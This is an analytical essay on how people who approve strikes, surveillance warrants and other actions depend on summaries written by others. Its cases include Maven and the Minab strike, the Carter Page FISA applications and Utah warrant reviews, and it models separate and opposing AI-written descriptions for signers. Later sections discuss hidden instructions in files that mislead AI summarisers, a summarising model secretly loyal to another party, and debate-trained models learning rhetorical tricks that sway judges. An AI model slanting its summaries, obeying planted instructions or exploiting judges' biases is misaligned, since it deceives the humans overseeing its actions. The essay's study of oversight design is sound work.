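Some CENTCOM staff counted on Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir, the supplier, says it is not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. American procedure already included an optional step, called target vetting, in which people do this check, but it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab.

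The evidence does not show that an AI system chose the school, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Planners working by hand would have started from the same bad entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Officials also blamed cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming opening assault that left less time to finalize the targets. Software contributed by making that assault possible. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the US could strike in a day, to more than 1,000. Staff also trusted the software too much. Maven combines sources, so it might have prevented the strike by including the analyst's note, if anyone had connected her tool to it.

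### What the officers would do without it

Human analysts, like machines, leave things out when they select intelligence. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Commanders who relied on them approved strikes based on whatever their staff had found time to read. The Israeli army similarly argues that its tools reduce errors by showing analysts more of the relevant intelligence.

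B. defended Lavender on different grounds. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A program has no desire for revenge, which is an advantage, but its users chose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths, and a desire for revenge could have influenced both choices.

In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller cell could miss more errors if some of those people used to notice mistakes. For example, if 20 people in the large cell and two in the small one handled each target, and each person had an independent 10% chance of spotting an error, the large cell would catch it 88% of the time and the small one 19%. A smaller cell could make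 up the difference by giving the two officers more time for each target, but armies have so far used the gain to strike more targets.

It is doubtful that civilians are safer as a result. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) found that harm to civilians rose after the US introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. Harm can also rise because a military strikes more often or under looser rules, so the finding weakens the claim that Maven protects civilians but doesn't prove that Maven endangers them.

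### Experiments on trust in a machine's identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how far people defer to AI in a security task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Manson's targeter, who went from scepticism to clicking "accept", fits the first part of this pattern.

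However, the participants were members of the public, and the advice was a simple identification that they could compare with a picture. Officers have training that should help them, but they also work to deadlines, which probably doesn't help. A written intelligence summary also gives its reader less to compare it with. The approval-screen studies came closer to that task because their volunteers had to judge a description against a history of events, but those volunteers had no military training either. Minab suggests a harder test for trained targeters, in which the file is consistent but wrong and the correction is in a record that nobody has told them to open.

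### Rules about the human, not the description

American policy still requires humans to select all targets, as Defense One reported in March 2026. The main written rules on human judgement contain little about the information the human relies on.

| Rule | Applies to | What it asks for | Nearest it comes to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface |
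| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Nuclear weapons | AI does not weaken nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Protects the checks that an order is genuine |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | Nothing |
| Israeli Intelligence Directorate procedure | All target identification | A trained analyst identifies the target and an authorised officer approves it | The analyst must examine the sources behind a software suggestion |

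None of the first three governs who writes what the human reads. The directive covers what a weapon may do after someone activates it. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer has approved raises no problem under it, wherever the coordinates came from. The requirement for an understandable interface applies to the weapon's controls, not the intelligence file.

The nuclear rules leave the same gap, in the situation where an approver has the least time. Suppose a president has a few minutes to read an AI-written account of an apparent missile attack, and orders a launch. A human made the decision and humans carry it out, so the order satisfies both rules even if the account is wrong or the model that wrote it is secretly loyal to someone else. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is also a political commitment rather than a treaty.

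The Israeli procedure goes further, because it requires the analyst to examine the information behind a recommendation. Abraham's sources describe a period when nobody enforced this requirement for junior suspects. Such a rule works only if officers have time to follow it, and an army can enforce it by limiting how many targets one analyst may approve in a day.

The arguments over Maven in 2026 also centred on whether a human decides. CSIS recounts that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is contesting the label in court. Its terms would not have restricted summaries that Claude wrote for a human approver. If another company's model replaces Claude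 in Maven, that model will write the summaries, and none of the three American rules entitles a commander to know about the change.

Some witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September testified that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI now identifies and recommends targets and leaves officers less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). Critics at the hearing extended the concern beyond weapons that select their own targets, which are the main subject of Directive 3000.09.

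## Surveillance applications in the United States: a court that hears one side

Everyone who worked on the Minab strike relied on a database entry that someone else had written. American judges who authorise spying on suspected foreign agents also rely on accounts written by others, and did so long before language models could write summaries. FBI agents and government lawyers write the request, several officials sign it, and normally nobody argues against it. In 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general (its internal watchdog), published a comparison of four such requests with the FBI's files. The FBI and the court had already tried some of the remedies now proposed for AI-written summaries on these human-written requests.

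### From an agent's form to a judge's order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets the government wiretap or search a person in the United States for intelligence purposes. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) must first find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. According to FBI guidance, probable cause is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil cases. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to continue.

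The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) describes the route of an application as it stood in 2016:

1. An FBI case agent fills in a form with the facts that he thinks establish probable cause. The form did not specifically ask for facts that pointed the other way.
2. FBI supervisors and lawyers review the form, and a Justice Department lawyer questions the agent and drafts the application.
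3. A legal adviser at the court reads the draft and sends back questions.
4. The agent and his supervisor check the facts against the file, and an agent at headquarters swears that they are true.
5. FBI lawyers confirm that the package is complete, and the FBI's director or deputy director certifies its intelligence purpose.
6. A senior Justice Department official approves it, often after first seeing it at or shortly before an oral briefing. In 2016 these briefings covered 20 to 30 applications a week.
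7. A judge signs the order, with or without a hearing.

In this chain the FBI investigators are the requester, and their files are the source record. The case agent and the Justice Department lawyer together act as the summariser. The target doesn't know about the application and so can't correct it. FBI policy acknowledges that the court therefore depends on the government's "full and accurate presentation of the facts", and requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

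### The Carter Page applications

On 21 October 2016 the court authorised surveillance of Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The FBI believed he was helping the Russian government to influence the election. Three other judges each renewed the order, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months. More senior officials than usual read the first application before it went to the court.

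Horowitz's office found seven significant errors or omissions in that application, and at least 17 by the time of the last renewal. Five of the original seven were omissions, and the other two were misstatements about Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whose research on Trump supplied the allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia. The application described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". His FBI handler told investigators that most of it had not been corroborated and that no criminal proceeding had used it.

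Together, the errors made the evidence look stronger than it was, as the exaggerations in the Birmingham police report did. The investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance or that the case agents had intended any misconduct, but they also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

### One missing fact and the people who signed

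The FBI supported its case partly with Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers, including one he met in 2007 and 2008. But Page had described four meetings with that officer to another US government agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. The agency employee who dealt with Page thought his account was candid. On 17 August 2016, the agency sent the FBI team a memorandum about its dealings with Page. Because Page had reported the meetings to his own government, they were weaker grounds for suspecting him.

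The application included the contacts but left out the relationship with the agency. On 28 September, the Justice Department lawyer who drafted it had inserted a comment asking whether there was any truth to Page's claim that he had given the agency information. The case agent replied the next day that this was "dated", that it had happened "years ago, when he was in Moscow", and that he considered it outside the application's scope. Page had left Moscow before the relationship began. The agent offered to get wording from the memorandum if the lawyer wanted to keep the point, but the lawyer dropped it.

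| Who | What they relied on | Why they missed or left out the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Case agent | The FBI's files, and probably the memorandum | He considered the relationship out of date |
| His supervisor | The evidence file, with supporting passages highlighted | He checked only facts that the application contained |
| Justice Department lawyer | The agent's written answer | He deferred to the agent |
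| Headquarters agent who swore to the facts | The application and the case agent's checks | He knew of nothing that contradicted them |
| FBI lawyers | A one-page memo and a checklist, as well as earlier drafts | They confirmed that the agents had completed the steps and that the evidence met the legal standard |
| FBI director and deputy attorney general | The application | The text had no visible gap |
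| The court | A draft, then the final application | Its legal adviser asked four questions, all about things the text contained |

The evidence file included the record of a 2009 interview in which Page told FBI agents that he gave the other agency information "on an ongoing basis". But the supervisor looked for the highlighted passages and did not necessarily read the rest of each document.

Everyone who reviewed the application after the drafting lawyer read a text shaped by the agent's wrong answer, so their signatures were not independent checks on this point. Some were also reassured by one another's support. Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told investigators that she did not think the application was a close call, partly because the FBI's experts and the department's own lawyers all believed in it.

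In the spring of 2017, after Page told reporters that he had helped American intelligence, the agent who was to swear to the last renewal tried to get a definite answer. An FBI lawyer contacted the other agency, whose liaison wrote back that Page had, or had had, a relationship with it, and pointed to the August memorandum. The lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the email and forwarded it to the agent, who relied on it and signed. The agent had asked the right question but got the answer through a colleague on the requester's side. The FBI already had the memorandum, which would have contradicted the altered email.

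The judges had approved all four applications, and Horowitz's office declined to speculate about whether full information would have changed their decisions. In July 2018 the Justice Department told the court about some of the omitted facts but maintained that the evidence had been sufficient. By December 2019 it had conceded that there had been too little evidence to establish probable cause for the last two applications, "if not earlier", as the FISC (2020) recounts. Soon after the inspector general's report, the FISC called the FBI's handling of the applications "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor" that the government owes it.

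### Checking each fact against the file

The FBI already required agents to tie every statement in a surveillance application to a source, a remedy people often suggest for AI summaries. In 2001, after the court complained of inaccuracies, the FBI adopted the Woods procedures, named for its lawyer Michael Woods. The case agent must keep a file with a supporting document for each factual assertion in the application. The agent checks each assertion, a supervisor repeats the check, and both sign a form. If they can't verify a statement, they must remove it or delay the application.

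This check should catch false statements when done properly, but it missed one in Page's case. The application claimed that Page had not refuted reports of his meetings with two Russian officials, but the document filed as support recorded that he had specifically denied meeting them. The procedures also require less than the word "verification" suggests. When a fact comes from an informant, the agent only has to show that the informant said it, so Steele's allegations could pass without corroboration.

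Other applications besides Page's also had poor files. In early 2020, auditors visited eight FBI field offices and examined 29 applications targeting Americans. Infosecurity Magazine's *OIG Lacks Confidence in FBI's Adherence to Woods Procedures* reports that the FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 all contained errors or inadequately supported facts. *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* (Klehm and Kurup, 2021) reports that by the time the audit ended in September 2021, it had found more than 400 instances of non-compliance in the sample.

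The auditors also looked at a wider set of more than 7,000 applications. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse'* reports that at least 183 of them, or under 3%, had a missing or incomplete file. In the sample of 29, 14% of the files were missing altogether, but the auditors picked that sample by judgement, not at random, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the FBI as a whole. The files also contained little evidence of how thoroughly supervisors had reviewed them.

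The Justice Department replied in August 2020 that most of the errors in the sample were minor and none invalidated a surveillance order (Gordon, 2020). That may well be right, because a missing document doesn't make a statement false. But the 400 instances only measure how well agents documented what they wrote. An agent could keep a flawless Woods file for an application that left out the target's work for another agency.

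The same limit applies to AI summaries with references. Software could open every cited document in seconds and expose a claim like the one about Page's missing denial, but it would not lead anyone to a fact the summary omits.

### A duty to disclose contrary facts

A duty to disclose facts that count against a request is meant to prevent omissions, and the government already had such a duty in 2016. The court's rules and FBI policy required applications to contain all material facts, and Justice Department lawyers routinely asked agents for exculpatory information. If the government later discovers that it left out a material fact, it must tell the court immediately.

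After an informant recorded a conversation with Page in October 2016, an FBI lawyer also reminded the FBI team that any exculpatory remarks were "probably the most important" information to pass on. The case agent sent the Justice Department some of what Page had said, including that the Russians would give him an "open checkbook", but not all of his denials.

The person building the case also had to decide which facts were contrary and relevant. Another campaign adviser, George Papadopoulos, had told an informant that, to his knowledge, nobody in the campaign was working with Russia on the release of stolen emails. The FBI team thought the denial sounded rehearsed and left it out. They may have been right about Papadopoulos, but Stuart Evans, who oversaw the Justice Department's applications, told investigators that a target's denials belong in an application even when the FBI disbelieves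 them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that agents may have substituted their own judgement for the lawyers' or the court's.

The duty would be stronger if it left less to the agent's judgement. A form could require the agent to state in every application whether the target has worked with another agency and whether he has denied the allegations, and to attach the document behind each answer. If the case agent had been required to attach the August memorandum, the lawyer would have seen the dates 2008 to 2013 and known that the answer was wrong. Fixed questions can't cover every important fact, but this one was foreseeable, since the lawyer had thought of it unprompted.

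The duty to correct past mistakes did little to help Page, because the department's letter about Papadopoulos's denials reached the court 21 months after the first application and about ten months after the surveillance had ended.

### Outside lawyers before the court

In an ordinary trial, the judge learns about one side's omissions from the other side. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 brought a limited version of this to the surveillance court, which now has a panel of outside experts it can appoint as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of legal interpretation, unless it finds that inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. The expert advises the judge and does not represent the target. The dispute over Page was about facts, so the 2015 rule did not clearly require the court to appoint anyone.

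The court has used outside experts in only a small share of its cases, mainly on points of law. In 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act came closer to addressing the problem in the Page case by requiring the court's presiding judge to designate one or more attorneys to review applications for electronic surveillance of Americans. These attorneys give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and of any weaknesses in the application. Their analysis plays a role similar to that of the opposing descriptions an AI system might write for an approver.

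Such a lawyer could probably have helped by pressing the FBI on why it relied so heavily on Steele, whose allegations it had not corroborated. If she had seen only the application, she would have been less help with the omitted relationship, because the text gave no hint of it. Even if she had suspected it and asked, she might have been told, as the drafting lawyer was, that it was dated and outside the scope. To do better, she would have needed the right to see the FBI's documents, including those the application did not cite.

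Cost is a weaker objection than it may appear. Ten full-time lawyers could spend two days on each of 25 applications a week, and fewer would be needed if they handled only applications that target Americans. Intelligence agencies have more reason to worry about secrecy, since every additional reader of the files could leak them. But the government already trusts many officials with these applications, and few of those officials have the job of finding faults in the applications.

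Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over Section 702, another part of the Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. Some of the collected messages are to or from Americans. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Advocacy groups want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected messages for Americans' communications. The court can still issue individual orders like the one against Page, because that power rests on a different part of the Act.

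In that debate, the approvers are members of Congress, who also depend on the requester's account. FBI director Kash Patel told them that the court itself had found over 99% of the bureau's searches compliant. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article opposed to the government's position, describes press reports of an undisclosed court ruling about agencies that used filtering tools to pick out Americans' messages from wider results and did not record this as searching. Few details are public, but if the reports are accurate, auditors could not have examined those searches, and the 99% covers only the ones that the agencies logged.

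### Three minutes for a warrant in Utah

For most American search warrants, a police officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a local judge rather than the surveillance court approves or refuses the search. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, studied how judges do this in Utah, where officers submit warrants through a statewide electronic system that records how long each review takes. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) calls their study the largest quantitative analysis of warrants to date.

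De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges eventually approved 98% of the requests, and over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. After allowing for the length and complexity of the warrants, the researchers concluded that judges had probably not read many of them carefully or in full.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless judging. Officers learn what judges accept and can drop a poor request before filing it, just as Justice Department lawyers abandon some surveillance applications during drafting. Short review times are stronger evidence. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that a judge had spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before letting an officer search a massage parlour. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 11 minutes.

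Court officials told the newspaper that a judge who approved a warrant quickly may have read it earlier and sent it back for changes, or that an officer may have filed several warrants with the same facts. Resubmitted warrants could account for at most half of the approvals made in under a minute, because judges approved fewer than five in 100 warrants after first sending them back. Repeated facts could account for some of the rest. The Utah judiciary has told KSL NewsRadio that the study has inaccuracies and problems with its methods. Judges elsewhere may not be as quick, though similar shortcomings are likely in other states, according to a scholarly review in Jotwell.

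More reading time would help judges notice contradictions and weak evidence. It would not have revealed Page's work with the other agency, since the officials and court staff who examined that application had far more than three minutes. Utah's judges, like the surveillance court, see only the requester's text, and fewer people review an ordinary affidavit before it reaches them.

Police forces can already buy software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. An officer who copies such a draft into an affidavit swears to an account he didn't write, and the judge may have no recording to compare it with. Suppose the draft doesn't mention that the suspect denied owning a bag of drugs. The officer was there, so he is the person best placed to notice the omission, but the crash study suggests that he may not remember the denial by the time he reads the draft.

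## Separate and opposing descriptions for each signer

American judges depend on the requester's text when they approve searches. An organisation that doesn't want its signers to do the same could give them accounts by different authors, or ask one author to argue against the request. The benefit depends on whether different authors miss different facts and whether people judge better after reading both sides. Researchers have evidence on both points, but little of it comes from people approving real actions.

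### Four ways to describe a request

Suppose five officials must now approve the reopening of the storm-damaged bridge. The transport department's file is still 300 pages long, and one page contains the fifth inspector's report of a growing crack.

In the usual arrangement, all five officials read one shared summary. This takes little work, and if one official misreads the summary, the others may notice. But if the summariser leaves out the crack, none of them learns of it.

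The city could instead give each official an independent description, which a summariser writes for that signer alone and which neither the requester nor the other signers control. Each summariser would work from all 300 pages, and the descriptions would leave every signer unaware of the crack only if all five summarisers omitted it.

Another option is to add an opposing description, written to make the case against approval. A summariser told to be neutral may judge that four favourable inspectors outweigh the fifth, while a writer looking for reasons to keep the bridge closed would start with the fifth.

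Software could also build the description by fixed rules. It might copy every inspector's name and recommendation into a list, so that nobody decides whether to include the dissent. The readable signing formats for cryptocurrency wallets work this way, as do approval prompts built from an AI agent's command. The rules help only if signers rely on their output. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a simulated approver decided from the agent's own explanation whenever the screen showed one. The rule-built description protected this approver only after the researchers removed or hid the explanation.

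| Design | Protects against | Leaves signers exposed to | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared summary | One signer misreading the page | Any omission from the page | Its single author |
| Separate summaries | Omissions that only some summarisers make | Omissions that all the summarisers make | Whoever chooses the summarisers |
| Opposing description | One-sided selection by the requester | Invented or exaggerated objections | The writer, and whoever grants access to the file |
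| Rule-built description | False or slanted wording | Facts that the rules don't cover | The author of the rules |

None of the four helps if the source record itself is wrong, as the target database was at Minab.

A search of research papers found no proposal to give government signers separate or opposing descriptions of an AI system's proposed actions, although official documents may contain one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people control AI agents, sorts approval mechanisms by six features, such as what the user approves and how much information she gets, but not by who writes the description. Parts of the idea exist. Forethought recommends that several officials approve military orders and that governments buy military AI from several providers, but does not suggest giving each official a different provider's description.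 The surveillance court can now call on outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in an application.

### Five signers and one missing fact

A simple calculation shows when separate summaries are worth having. Suppose the source record contains the fact that makes a request dangerous, and a summariser omits this fact 10% of the time. A signer who sees the fact objects 80% of the time, and a signer who doesn't see it consents.

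If any objection blocks the action, a shared summary lets the request through in two ways. The summariser may omit the fact, in which case all five signers consent. Or it may include the fact and all five signers may ignore it:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ = 0.1003, or 10.0%

With separate summaries, each signer has her own 10% chance of not seeing the fact, so the probability that she consents is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

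and the request passes only if all five do:

0.28⁵ = 0.0017, or 0.17%

Separate summaries therefore reduce the risk almost 60-fold. The benefit nearly vanishes if three consents are enough. With a shared summary that includes the fact, the probability that at least three of the five signers consent anyway is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0579

so the request passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0579 = 0.152, or 15.2%. With separate summaries the same formula applies, but with 0.28 in place of 0.2 and 0.72 in place of 0.8. The result is 0.138, or 13.8%.

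| Consents needed | Passes with a shared summary | Passes with separate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 4 of 5 | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 33.6% | 43.0% |

If only two of five signers must consent, separate summaries make matters worse. A shared summary that includes the fact warns all five at once. With separate summaries, it is more likely that some signers miss the fact, and two who miss it are enough to approve the action.

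Under the three-of-five rule, separate summaries help so little because signers who see the danger still consent a fifth of the time. If every signer who saw the danger objected, 10% of dangerous requests would still get through with a shared summary, but only 0.9% with separate summaries. Better descriptions and more careful signers therefore work best together.

Requiring anyone who objects to send her reason to the other signers before the vote counts recovers much of the loss, even if three consents are still enough. With separate summaries, somebody almost always sees the fact and objects, so the others learn of it too, and the request passes 5.8% of the time instead of 13.8%. With a shared summary, the change makes no difference, because nobody has a reason to send if the summary omits the fact.

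### How many summarisers one party controls

The 10% rate applies to accidental omissions. If a requester is trying to hide the crack, the risk depends instead on how many summarisers he controls. He needs only one if the signers share a summary, but if they have separate summaries, the number depends on the voting rule. This assumes that the summarisers he controls always omit the crack and the rest behave as before.

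| Summarisers he controls | Passes if all five must consent | Passes if three consents are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Under the three-of-five rule, an attacker who controls two signers' summarisers has a better than even chance of getting an action approved, because he needs only one of the other three signers to approve it by mistake.

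Five summarisers may also be less independent than they appear. If one office writes the instructions for all of them and tells them to cover only the budget, five companies' models will all leave out the legal basis. If all five run on one supplier's platform, whoever controls that platform controls them all, as Bybit's attackers controlled the page that its signers read. The requester also writes much of the file, and hidden instructions in it, like those in the supplier's note that Hossain and colleagues describe, could mislead several summarisers at once. A count of independent summarisers should therefore consider whether they share instructions, suppliers or inputs.

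### Do different models miss different facts?

Even if every party is honest, the 0.17% figure assumes that the five summarisers make their omissions independently. Buying models from five companies may not ensure this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models make similar mistakes.

Researchers compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among the wrong answers at random. They agreed 60% of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

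Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often than two from different companies in this collection, and about seven points more often in a larger one. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, so an organisation that picks the five best summarisers on the market may be picking five that make similar errors.

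Models that judge answers show the same problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible panel of three drawn from five strong AI judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. If three judges of that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

None of this measures omissions from summaries. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, not how often two summarisers skip the same fact, so their 60% should not go straight into the five-signer calculation. It is still easy to test how sensitive that calculation is to shared omissions. Suppose that each summariser still omits the dangerous fact 10% of the time, but that some of those omissions are shared by all five, perhaps because the fact is in a footnote or an annex.

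| Share of omissions common to all five | Dangerous requests that pass when all five must consent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| One in ten | 1.1% |
| Three in ten | 3.1% |
| Six in ten | 6.1% |
| All | 10.0% |

If one omission in ten is common to all five summarisers, the risk is nearly seven times what it would be if their omissions were independent, though still far below the risk from a single shared summary. An organisation could estimate its own overlap by planting a decisive fact in old files and counting how often several summarisers omit it from the same file. It would probably get more variety by giving the summarisers different instructions, such as asking one to cover safety and another the law, than by buying the same general summary from five companies.

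### Double-checks that were not independent

Human checkers lose their independence even more easily, as hospitals have found when checking medicines. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient gets it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose herself, and primed if the first nurse shares information that may influence her, such as his own answer.

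Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these and an independent one for 36. The required double-checks had no significant link with fewer errors, though the results are also compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error.

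With only 36 independent checks, the study can't settle whether they work. It does show that they were rare at the hospital, even though its nurses followed the double-checking rule more than nine times in ten. Errors were less likely when double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it. Perhaps nurses check more attentively when they have a reason to, or the nurses who volunteer are already more careful.

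The reasons for weak checks are familiar from other approvals. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that these reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. They also cite research suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a hospital study, a nurse explained why she didn't repeat the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

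Signers with separate summaries could slip into the same habits. If the approval software shows each signer which colleagues have already consented, the fifth signer is in the same position as a primed nurse or Ben Zhou at Bybit. Hiding earlier decisions until everyone has recorded a first view would be easy. Stopping the requester from calling all five signers with his own version would be harder.

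### Why opposition should bring out the facts

Separate summarisers may all overlook a fact because none of them has a reason to look for it, but an opponent does have a reason. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can lead even a naive decision-maker to the choice she would make with full information. This result requires that the parties know the facts, that they may withhold facts but not falsify them, and that for any wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one.

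*Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by Gentzkow and Kamenica, adds more authors to their prosecutor model. In the earlier example, the requester's summariser gives a favourable label to 60 of 100 requests, of which 30 are acceptable, and the approver consents to all 60. Suppose an opponent who wants refusals can also investigate any request. His best reply is to prove that one of the acceptable requests is acceptable. Of the 59 others with a favourable label, 29 are acceptable, so each has a 49% chance of being acceptable and the approver refuses them all. The requester then does better by proving that those 29 are acceptable too. Whenever a group mixes acceptable and unacceptable requests, either the requester or the opponent gains by revealing more about it, so they stop only when the approver knows the truth about every request.

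The opponent in this example can investigate everything and can't invent anything. A lawyer who sees only the FBI's application doesn't meet the first condition, and a language model that makes up a defect doesn't meet the second. The theory also assumes that the approver recognises proof when she sees it, an assumption that experiments with people can test.

### Debates before human judges

AI safety researchers have tested opposing accounts in a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides between them. The researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, which they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. That adviser is more like a requester's summariser than a neutral one, because its task is to persuade.

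Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. AI systems that had read the stories could quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% after an AI debate. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Of the experiments, this one is the most like an approval, because the judges depended on others for the content of a text they couldn't see.

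Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known technologies and chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief.

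| Experiment | Right before any advice | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (separate unaided test) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (one adviser), 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (one adviser), 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three, but final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment was only 57.6%, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Much of the gain came from correcting false beliefs. When the researchers combined the separate verdicts of several judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when they gave more weight to confident judges.

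Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing (63.0% before, 62.2% after). The judges had all read the same debate and had no new facts to give one another. Signers with separate summaries would have new facts to share, so this result doesn't count against making them circulate their objections.

Other results are less favourable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences about which an AI checker was least sure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People shown two AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, did no better, and the researchers suggest that they may have ignored the reports. People shown only search results and quoted passages, without AI reasoning,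 were right 73.3% of the time, but this advantage disappeared in a later round, when the checkers had more practice.

The opposing reports in this study were single statements with no replies, and the sentences had been hard for the AI. Both could explain why the reports failed where Khan and colleagues' debates succeeded. The success of plain quotations is more useful for approvals, because quotations are easy to produce and a signer can check them.

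Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying failure in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavier with jargon, logically flawed, or built around an early claim, without changing the evidence. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the slanted side. They kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the rhetoric in ordinary debates may be weaker. But a model that learns to win debates may discover such tricks by itself.

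Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so part of the gap may exist because some stories were easier. An approval system could avoid the problem by reversing the order for some signers.

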